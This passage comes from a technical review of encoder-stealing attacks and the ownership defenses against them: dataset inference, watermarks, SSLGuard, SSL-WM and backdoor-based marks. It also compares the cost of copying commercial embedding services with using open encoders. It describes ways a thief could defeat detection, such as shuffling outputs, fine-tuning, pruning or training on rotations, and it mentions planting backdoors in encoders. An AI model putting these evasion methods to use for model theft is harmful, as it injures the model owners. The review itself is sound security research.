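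The next table shows results for copies of the house-number victim as the thief sends more CIFAR10 images. The victim's accuracy on house numbers is 80.5%.

| Suspect encoder | Accuracy on house numbers | p-value | Cosine score | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 500 queries | 19.3% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Copy, 5,000 queries | 58.1% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Copy, 8,000 queries | 72.6% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
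| Copy, 10,000 queries | 72.3% | 0.006 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Copy, 20,000 queries | 73.4% | 2×10⁻⁷ | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 75.1% | 1×10⁻¹⁷ | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | | 0.62 | 0.007 | 0.90 |

*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* presents the detection of the copy made with 10,000 queries as a strength, because 10,000 is less than 15% of the size of the victim's training set. But the copy made with 8,000 queries is just as accurate and gives an inconclusive result, so a thief who stopped there might escape detection. With the ImageNet victim and house-number queries, the test missed every copy made with 30,000 queries or fewer. The copy made with 10,000 had a p-value of 0.079, the same as one of the independent encoders.

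The cosine score works better if the thief hasn't disguised the copy. Even the useless 500-query copy scores 0.24, while no independent encoder scores above 0.01, because two encoders trained separately use unrelated coordinates. A thief can defeat the test by shuffling the order of the output numbers, which cuts the 50,000-query copy's score from 0.69 to 0.003. An owner could probably undo a plain shuffle by pairing the outputs that rise and fall together over many images, but other disguises would be harder to reverse. A high score also isn't proof of copying if both companies started from the same public network, as with the text encoders built on BERT in Jha and colleagues' translation experiment.

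Shuffling barely affects the mutual information score, but the score is a poor test of copying. The independent encoder in the table scores 0.90, higher than a copy made with 10,000 queries. The group attributes such high scores to the approximation used to calculate them.

### Could an honest encoder fail?

Dataset inference detects whether an encoder learned from certain images, but not whether it did so through the owner's API. In the experiments, all three victims had trained on public datasets, but no independent encoder had trained on the victim's data. If another laboratory trained its own encoder on ImageNet, that encoder would presumably overfit to the same images and be wrongly identified as stolen.

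The test therefore makes sense only for data that nobody else has, but many encoders train partly on images from the open web, which rivals collect too. An owner could run the test on only the private images in its training set, since the method doesn't need the whole set. But that gives the arbitrator fewer images, and the signal depends on having many.

The fresh images matter as much, because if they differ from the private ones in lighting or subject, any encoder may embed the two sets differently, and one that wasn't copied could fail the test. The group had to divide the house-number images again because the dataset's official training and test sets follow different distributions. Under their protocol, the arbitrator pools all the images and splits them at random before the owner trains the encoder. An owner who didn't set aside a random sample in advance may have no suitable fresh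 images left. A dishonest owner could also present a rival's training images as its own private data, so the arbitrator would need proof of when the owner acquired them.

The arbitrator in the paper has full access to the private images and to every encoder. The calculation uses only embeddings, so an owner could in principle run it through the suspect's API. The ImageNet version used 150,000 training images plus fresh ones, or about 200,000 if the fresh set matched part B. Embedding that many images would cost $24 at Google's current price. But the owner would have to send its private images to the company it suspects, and the test wouldn't work if that company sells only labels or search results, because it needs embeddings.

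Cont-Steal raises two objections to the defense. The first is that a thief can train the copy further for a downstream task. Doing this to a copy made with house-number images lowered its mutual information score from 0.41 to 0.17 and its cosine score from 0.39 to 0, close to the independent encoder's 0.11 and 0. Cont-Steal concludes that the extra training disables the defense, but it reports only the similarity scores and not the t-test, which is the part that identifies a thief, so its evidence is incomplete. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that openly released encoders are normally trained on very large public datasets.

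The group accepts that the test may be inconclusive for a real copy and may wrongly flag an independent encoder. It suggests using the similarity scores as supporting evidence.

### Teaching the encoder a secret distinction

A watermark doesn't depend on the training data being private, but the owner has to plan for it. Dziedzic and colleagues made one by training their encoder to detect rotation, an alteration SimCLR doesn't use, while it learned through contrastive training to ignore SimCLR's usual alterations.

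An owner can build a watermark into the encoder while training it. For every training image, the owner makes one version turned by 0° to 180° and another turned by 180° to 360°. A small network, the augmentation predictor, learns to tell from the embedding which range the angle came from. The owner trains the encoder and the predictor together, so the encoder learns to keep this information in its embeddings. To test a suspect encoder, the owner sends it rotated images and applies the predictor to the embeddings it returns. The predictor should do better than chance on a copy's embeddings, but it gets about 50% on those of an independently trained encoder.

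Copies of a CIFAR10 encoder made with 10,000 queries predicted rotations better than the benign encoder did, with an effect size of 0.07 and a p-value of 6×10⁻¹⁴. With 50,000 queries, the effect size was 0.11. For an encoder trained on house numbers, the corresponding effect sizes were 0.06 and 0.09. If the effect size is a difference in accuracy, the 10,000-query CIFAR10 copies predicted the rotation correctly about 57% of the time. The watermark is faint, and the p-value is tiny because the effect was measured many times. The watermark appeared in copies made with several different losses.

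Dziedzic and colleagues name two strong assumptions, that honest encoders do not contain the same information and that the thief does not guess which alteration is secret. The first is less safe than the 50% figure suggests, because some self-supervised methods train encoders to predict how far an image has been rotated. The owner's predictor would probably still fail on such an encoder, because it was trained on the owner's coordinates, but then it should also fail on a copy whose coordinates were shuffled. An owner who retrained the predictor for each suspect would catch the shuffled copy but might also accuse the honest encoder.

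Dziedzic and colleagues argue that removing the mark would take as much insight and computation as training from scratch, though they leave a full test to later work. StolenEncoder, which reuses one embedding for many altered versions of an image, suggests an easier way. If the thief includes rotations among those versions, the surrogate learns to ignore rotation, and the mark should fade without extra queries.

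### A backdoor that copies don't inherit

An owner can also reuse a known attack as a watermark. BadEncoder plants a backdoor in an image encoder, so that classifiers built on it misclassify any picture containing a secret patch. The Cont-Steal paper tested this by putting such a backdoor into a CIFAR10 encoder, copying the encoder, and measuring how often the patch still worked. In each test, the thief's queries came from the same dataset as the downstream task.

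| Downstream task | Watermarked encoder | Copy | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| STL10 | 99.9% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| House numbers | 99.9% | 30.3% | 10.3% |
| Clothing | 99.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

Only the house-number copy showed a possible trace of the backdoor. The thief's photographs don't contain the secret patch, so the copy is never trained on an embedding that the backdoor has changed. EmbMarker avoids this problem because its trigger words appear in ordinary text.

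### Rehearsing the theft

Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, solved the problem by simulating the theft while adding the watermark. Their method fine-tunes an existing encoder and gives the owner a secret key with three parts: a vector of 256 numbers, 100 verification images, each with a patch over 35% of its area, and a small network called the decoder. The decoder turns the watermarked encoder's embedding of each verification image into a vector close to the secret one. Given embeddings from any other encoder, it should return an unrelated vector.

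Two random vectors of 256 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06, so a similarity of 0.5 would be a very strange accident. The watermark rate is the share of verification images that exceed this level:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(G(E(x)),\, k) > 0.5\big]$$

Here D is the set of verification images, E is the suspect encoder, G is the decoder, k is the secret vector, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The owner claims the suspect encoder was copied if the rate is above 0.5.

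During fine-tuning, a third model called the shadow encoder plays the thief. The training program updates three things in turn:

- The shadow encoder learns to match the watermarked encoder's embeddings of ordinary photographs, as a real surrogate would.
- The patch and the decoder change until the secret vector comes out of both the watermarked encoder and the shadow encoder, but not out of the original clean one.
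- The watermarked encoder learns to give the secret on verification images while staying close to the clean encoder on all others.

The backdoor lacked the second step. The shadow encoder never trains on the patch, so the program has to find a patch that works through features any copy learns from ordinary photographs.

Cong and colleagues watermarked three public ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL. Downstream accuracy changed by less than two points. They then copied each encoder with a cosine loss and 50,000 unlabeled STL10 images, and measured the watermark rate in the copies.

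| Attack | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 surrogate | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Larger surrogate (ResNet-101) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 surrogate, different STL10 images | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 surrogate, watermark made without a shadow encoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the rehearsal, the copies lost the watermark completely (last row), while the copy of the BYOL encoder still scored 94.5% on STL10.

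The owner needs the suspect's embeddings but not its weights, and checking 100 images takes about two seconds. Adding the watermark took 11 to 18 hours on one graphics processor. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* objects that owners must add watermarks during training, which would be impractical for large encoders that already exist, but SSLGuard largely avoids this problem by fine-tuning an existing encoder.

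SSLGuard also produced no false matches between the three encoders, which were trained independently on the same public dataset, ImageNet, with the same architecture. Each owner's key gave a watermark rate of 0.00 on the other two. Dataset inference hasn't been tested this way.

The tested attacks were close to the one simulated with the shadow encoder, though. The first attack in the table used the same setup as the shadow encoder, a ResNet-50 trained with a cosine loss on the same 50,000 STL10 images. The second changed only the size of the network, and the third used different images from the same collection. Cong and colleagues chose the settings that made the best copies, which is reasonable, but none of the three attacks used a contrastive loss or a different kind of picture. Cont-Steal with ImageNet photographs would be a harder test.

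They also tried to remove the mark from the watermarked encoder itself, as a thief who had obtained the weights might. The mark survived added noise, fine-tuning and most pruning (deleting the smallest weights). The lowest rate was 0.50, for the BYOL encoder with 40% of its weights pruned. Cong and colleagues take this as support for their threshold, but their rule requires a rate above 0.5, so that encoder would have escaped detection. They note that the similarity threshold could be lower, since clean encoders score 0.

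Later work on classifiers follows the same idea. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *T2S* that ordinary watermarks disappear because the neurons that respond to the trigger are separate from those that handle normal inputs, and extraction copies only the latter. An earlier method adjusted the trigger images until they worked on a simulated stolen model. T2S keeps the trigger fixed and instead adjusts the protected model, calculating how each change would affect the watermark in the simulated copy. After one pass of this training, the watermark in real copies was much stronger. T2S uses class labels and probabilities, so encoders would need a different version.

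### When the suspect returns only labels

SSLGuard needs raw embeddings, but a company that has stolen an encoder may sell only a classifier. Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a watermark for that case in *SSL-WM*. They assume the thief takes the encoder's weights, for instance through malware or a dishonest administrator, and trains a classifier on top. The owner can see only the classifier's answers and doesn't know in advance what its classes will be.

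SSL-WM trains the encoder to give nearly the same embedding to every input that contains a secret trigger. Any classifier built on the encoder will then tend to put all these inputs in one class, though the owner can't predict which. The owner sends the suspect inputs with and without the trigger and compares the entropy of the predicted classes for the two groups. For a ten-class classifier, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if it spreads ordinary inputs evenly over its classes, and 0 if it puts every triggered input in the same class.

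The owner then computes an outlier index, which measures how far the triggered group's entropy lies from that of ordinary groups, relative to their usual variation. For example, if ordinary groups have an entropy of about 3.2 and typically vary by 0.1, an entropy of 0.2 gives an index of 30. Lv and colleagues claim ownership when the index is above 3. The index averaged 33.5 for stolen encoders across image and text tasks, and the highest value for a clean model was 1.22. The watermark lowered accuracy by 0.41% on average. Pruning 90% of the weights of the image models pushed the index below 3, but also reduced their accuracy to 17.5%. In the same setting, SSLGuard couldn't verify ownership on any of three image tasks.

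This evidence concerns stolen weights. A surrogate trained on embeddings of ordinary pictures, by contrast, never sees the trigger. SSL-WM has no shadow encoder to make up for this, so its mark might disappear as BadEncoder's did.

### Related tests with other aims

For services that embed both images and text, Tang and colleagues' VLPMarker watermarks CLIP with a rotation. It doesn't require training the encoder, but the owner needs raw embeddings to check a suspect for the watermark.

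*StegGuard* (2023) uses fingerprinting, which bases the test on the finished encoder's behavior and adds no mark. One network embeds secrets and another extracts them. The method covers encoders trained with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and masked autoencoders.

*SSL-Auth* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, tampering with an encoder on its way to a customer, for example by adding a backdoor. A trusted platform stores some key images. The customer embeds them with the encoder they received and uploads the results, and the platform compares these with the original encoder's embeddings. If any cosine similarity is not very close to 1, someone has changed the encoder. An attacker who knows the key images could train the altered encoder to return the right embeddings for them, so a second version of the test converts embeddings into pictures, which magnifies small differences.

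Li and colleagues call SSL-Auth a fragile watermark because any change to the encoder should break it. A watermark that proves copying must instead survive in an encoder whose weights are entirely new. Even a good copy would fail the SSL-Auth check, as would an unrelated encoder, so the check can't distinguish between them.

### When two parties claim the same encoder

An ownership test is useless if the thief can pass it too. Lv and colleagues showed that an earlier encoder watermark has this flaw. Its trigger is a patch that makes classifiers give any answer except the right one, and many other patches do the same. The researchers generated one from the encoder, without knowing the owner's secret, and it passed the ownership test 92% of the time.

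When Cong and colleagues ran SSLGuard a second time on a watermarked encoder, as a thief might, both the old key and the new one matched. An arbitrator could settle the competing claims by testing the owner's original encoder, which should contain only the owner's mark.

False claims against an honest company are harder to rule out. The owner's decoder is a trained network, so someone could buy a rival's embeddings of 100 chosen pictures and train a decoder to turn them into any vector. The rival's encoder would then have a perfect watermark rate even though it wasn't copied. Cong and colleagues' undetectability test doesn't cover this, because it used keys made for other encoders. To prevent it, the owner would have to deposit the whole key with a third party before the suspect encoder appeared, as with the trigger words in EmbMarker.

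Proof-of-learning lets a verifier confirm who trained the original encoder, but it doesn't identify copies. The owner saves intermediate weights during training, and the verifier repeats some of the updates to check them, which takes a lot of compute.

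## Is copying a closed encoder still worthwhile when open ones are strong?

Someone who only wants good text search now has little reason to copy a closed encoder. Free encoders for text now match or beat the commercial ones on the main public tests, and a free encoder from 2024 already searched better than the copies that Tamber and colleagues made that year. Copying can still be worthwhile for someone who needs one particular encoder, for example because they already hold millions of its embeddings or want to manipulate a search engine that uses it.

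### Open and closed text encoders in late 2026

An open-weight encoder is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard* lists the October 2026 standings on the current MTEB boards. Future AGI sells tools for testing AI systems and has no encoder of its own. Microsoft (2026) adds multilingual scores for several commercial models, though it was promoting its own open encoder, Harrier. A blank in the table means neither source gives a score.

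| Encoder | Weights | Access | English score | Multilingual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Harrier, largest version | 27 billion | Open (MIT license) | | 74.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 7.6 billion | Open (Apache 2.0 license) | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | Undisclosed | Paid API | | 69.9 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | Undisclosed | Paid API | 73.3 | 68.4 |
| Microsoft Harrier, smallest version | 270 million | Open (MIT license) | | 66.5 |
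| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Undisclosed | Paid API | | 58.9 |

Both licenses in the table allow commercial use. The smallest Harrier scores 7.6 points higher than OpenAI's encoder and has fewer weights than BERT large, the network that Tamber and colleagues trained to imitate that encoder. On this test, even a perfect copy of OpenAI's encoder would score lower than a smaller model that anyone can download. However, the test covers many languages, and OpenAI's encoder, which dates from January 2024, has no complete score on the English board.

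A closed model, ingot-8b-r3, tops the English leaderboard, but its score of 75.98 is only 0.01 above that of the open model QZhou-Embedding. Some models were also trained on data from the tests. By Future AGI's count, Qwen3-Embedding-8B did not train on data from 95% of the English tasks. The figure is 82% for ingot-8b-r3 and only 48% for QZhou-Embedding, so Qwen's score is the most convincing of the three.

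An encoder that ranks high on one leaderboard may do poorly elsewhere. *MTEB-PT* (Stekel, 2026) tested 73 open and 20 commercial encoders on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, excluding translated texts. Among the 55 models that also appeared on the multilingual leaderboard, Nvidia's open Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B ranked third there and 49th in Portuguese.

Open and closed models compared much as they did on the larger leaderboards. The closed Gemini Embedding 001 averaged 0.682 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the open Qwen3-Embedding-8B came second with 0.670. Stekel repeated the ranking on 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and could not reliably order the top six. Google's open EmbeddingGemma, with about 300 million weights, scored 0.649, about level with OpenAI's larger model at 0.645. Commercial encoders led on the search tasks, but the margins could be due to chance.

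There is also evidence that paid models still lead in some fields. AIMultiple's *Embedding Benchmarks* tested 29 encoders on searches of legal contracts, technical support pages and medical texts. Two Voyage models and a preview of Gemini Embedding 2 had the three highest average scores, between 0.932 and 0.943, on nDCG for the first three results. The benchmark covers only three datasets and the top scores are close together, but it is closer to what search customers pay for than an average over dozens of mixed tasks.

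Stekel's results may also understate how well the best commercial models handle long documents, because the tests cut every input to 512 tokens. When Stekel raised the limit to 2,048 tokens for one open encoder, its score on a set of long tax documents rose by nearly a quarter. One of the paid encoders in the top six, voyage-context-4, is designed for long documents, so the 512-token limit hid any advantage it has on them.

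### A free encoder against the 2024 copies

*Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced five free encoders from the software company Snowflake. According to Tamber and colleagues, the one built on BERT base scored 55.1 on MTEB's search tasks, about the same as both services. This score isn't directly comparable with the copies' scores of about 47 on BEIR because the averages cover different datasets, 15 for MTEB and 17 for BEIR. The two services score about 55 on the MTEB average and under 53 on the BEIR average.

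Thirteen datasets appear in both averages, so a fair comparison is possible on those. Merrick and colleagues list per-dataset scores for a variant trained almost exactly like the released model, which averaged 54.7 on MTEB's search tasks. They trained the variant partly on questions from three of the 13 datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER), so the last column of the table leaves those out, along with Climate-FEVER, which is closely related to FEVER. All figures are averages of the published nDCG@10 scores, and each copy embeds both questions and documents.

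| Encoder | 13 shared datasets | 9 remaining datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic-Embed variant (BERT base) | 56.5 | 52.4 |
| Cohere's API | 55.4 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI's API | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Copy of Cohere's encoder (BERT large) | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| Copy of OpenAI's encoder (BERT large) | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Copy of Cohere's encoder (BERT base) | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Copy of OpenAI's encoder (BERT base) | 45.9 | 45.5 |

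When the datasets it trained on are excluded, the free encoder loses its small lead over the two services but still matches them. It also still beats every copy by at least four points, including copies with three times as many weights. In 2024, downloading Arctic-Embed would have given someone a better search tool than paying to copy either service.

The copies probably fell short because they were trained only on web passages and search questions from one collection. Merrick and colleagues trained first on 308 million question-document pairs, mostly from web search, and then on about a million harder examples. The second stage raised the variant's MTEB search score from 47.0 to 54.7. An attacker could train a copy further on similar examples, but that would make its embeddings less faithful to the victim's.

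Copying saved little computation. The two training stages for an Arctic-Embed model of this size took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors, or nearly 200 processor-hours. The BERT base copies took 104 hours each on one slower processor. Copying also avoids the dozens of experiments that Merrick and colleagues ran and the work of collecting and filtering the data, but so does downloading the finished model.

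The copy trained on both services' embeddings at once also falls short. It averages about 50 on the four BEIR datasets that Tamber and colleagues used to test it, while the Arctic-Embed variant averages 52.7. The services' own combined embeddings average 56.5, so they beat the Arctic-Embed variant, but the copy lost that advantage. The same method also works with open encoders as teachers. For example, Microsoft trained Harrier's smaller versions with guidance from the largest one.

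Copying a service for its quality therefore makes sense only if the service leads the best free encoder by more than the copy loses. In Stekel's test, the lead was 0.012 out of 0.682, or less than 2%. On BEIR, the BERT large copies lost about 11% of the originals' scores. The loss is smaller on familiar text, and a larger surrogate might reduce it on other text. But even a perfect copy of the leader would gain less than 2%, a difference Stekel could not distinguish from chance.

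### The attack at today's prices

OpenAI hasn't changed the price of its larger model, so embedding the roughly 677 million tokens in the 2024 attack would still cost $88. CostBench, a price tracker, also lists half-price rates, probably for batch jobs with delayed results, which would lower the cost to $44.

The table shows what the same text would cost from other services. The prices come from Future AGI and Stekel, except Cohere's, which comes from CloudPrice, another price tracker. The costs are based on the same token count for every service, which is only roughly accurate.

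| Encoder to copy | Price per million tokens | Cost of 677 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | $0.02 | $14 |
| Voyage voyage-4 | $0.06 | $41 |
| Voyage voyage-4-large | $0.12 | $81 |
| Cohere Embed 5 Pro | $0.12 | $81 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | $0.13 | $88 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | $0.15 | $102 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 2 | $0.20 | $135 |

Training BERT large would add $198 at the 2024 rental rate, bringing the total to between $212 and $333. Voyage doesn't charge for a customer's first 200 million tokens, enough for about 2.7 million texts of the length Tamber and colleagues used. They got a fairly good copy of Cohere's encoder for web passages with 400,000 texts.

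An attacker today would also have better targets than in 2024. In Stekel's test, voyage-context-4 scored higher than OpenAI's larger model at a slightly lower price.

These prices also weaken the financial motive for copying. AIMultiple lists a small encoder, pplx-0.6b, at $0.004 per million tokens, about a thirtieth of OpenAI's price. A customer who finds OpenAI too expensive can switch to a model like that without training anything. A copy also wouldn't help the many customers who pay for a closed service to avoid running their own servers, because they would have to run the copy themselves.

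### Searching embeddings that already exist

A customer with a large collection of stored embeddings has a better reason to copy the closed encoder, because a free encoder can't search them as they are. The customer can embed the documents again with another encoder, translate between the two embedding spaces, or copy the original encoder.

Embedding everything again is usually cheapest. At $0.02 per million tokens, it would cost $14 for a collection the size of the one Tamber and colleagues used, compared with $286 for the copy of OpenAI's encoder. At that price, a copy would save money only for a customer with more than about 14 billion tokens to embed, or nearly 200 million web passages.

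Translation costs even less, but the rotations Zhao and colleagues tested kept a median of only 60% of the new encoder's recall. Tamber and colleagues' copies, used to embed only the questions, kept 98% of Cohere's score on BEIR and 90% of OpenAI's. The two studies used different datasets and measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a full copy is more useful than a simple map unless the two encoders are closely related. Jha and colleagues' translator could help someone who can no longer query the old encoder, but only with familiar kinds of text.

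An attacker can combine translating and copying. A free encoder with a linear map on top is already a crude copy, and training the encoder's own weights along with the map improves the copy. An attacker in 2026 could start from Qwen's or Microsoft's encoder instead of BERT. These encoders already rank documents well, so the attacker might need far fewer queries to learn how the victim arranges them.

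A copy also protects against losing access. If a provider withdraws an old encoder, customers can no longer embed questions to search their stored documents. They would have to embed the whole collection again with another encoder, which is impossible if they kept the embeddings but not the texts. A copy that embeds only questions would let them keep searching.

While the service is still running, even someone who has stolen a database of embeddings doesn't need a copy of the encoder to search it, because they can buy a question's embedding from the same provider for a tiny fraction of a cent. A copy helps them only if they want to avoid leaving a record, or if the provider transforms embeddings differently for each account, as in the B4B defense.

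### Specialized encoders and other kinds of input

General leaderboards are a weak guide to how well an encoder works in a specific field. Voyage sells separate models for code, finance and law, and the AIMultiple results suggest that closed models may still be ahead on legal and medical search. A provider with private training data, such as hospital records, might have an encoder that no public model can match.

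In some fields, though, the standard specialized encoder is already freely available. According to *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), academic search tools widely use SPECTER2, an open encoder trained on citations between papers.

Specialized encoders are probably also easier to copy. The attacker can send text from the encoder's field and needs the copy to work only there, so the large losses that Tamber and colleagues saw on unfamiliar subjects matter less. A defense such as B4B would also add little noise to the responses to such narrow queries.

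The text leaderboards also don't measure images, audio or video. For images, CLIP has been free since 2021, and Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3 are newer encoders with downloadable weights. Services that embed several kinds of input in one space are harder to judge. Harrier's largest version beats Gemini Embedding 2 on multilingual text, but it can't embed photographs or recordings, so its lead doesn't help a company that wants to search video with written questions. Copying a multimodal service is also more expensive, because images cost far more to embed than text.

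### Manipulating search rankings

Open encoders don't reduce the value of a copy for someone who wants to push a page up a particular search engine's results. The attack that Tamber and colleagues warn of requires that search engine's own encoder, or a very faithful copy of it, regardless of how good the encoder is.

The spread of open encoders also makes this kind of manipulation easier. An attacker who identifies the free model behind a search engine can download that exact encoder instead of extracting a copy. Companies that switch from a closed encoder to an open one save money, but attackers no longer have to copy the model first.

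### Contracts, licenses and known cases

Copying a service can also break a contract. OpenAI's business terms have barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, though a version from late 2023 made an exception for embedding models and classifiers that customers don't distribute or sell. Under such a clause, a customer could copy the encoder for their own searches but couldn't offer it as a rival service. The wording may have changed since, and other providers may allow less.

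Some open encoders can't be used commercially. Stekel notes that the licenses for Linq-Embed-Mistral, SFR-Embedding and Jina-v5 forbid it. NV-Embed-v2, which led the English MTEB board in August 2024, also has a non-commercial license, but it ranks 24th on the current English board, so businesses lose little by avoiding it.

There is no well-known case of a company selling a copy of a rival's encoder. Researchers made the published copies of commercial encoders (Clarifai's, OpenAI's and Cohere's). This doesn't show that theft is rare, because a company that copies an encoder for its own use leaves no public trace. But anyone planning to sell a general text-embedding service can now legally offer Qwen's or Microsoft's encoder, with better test scores than the 2024 copies and no risk of an ownership test.
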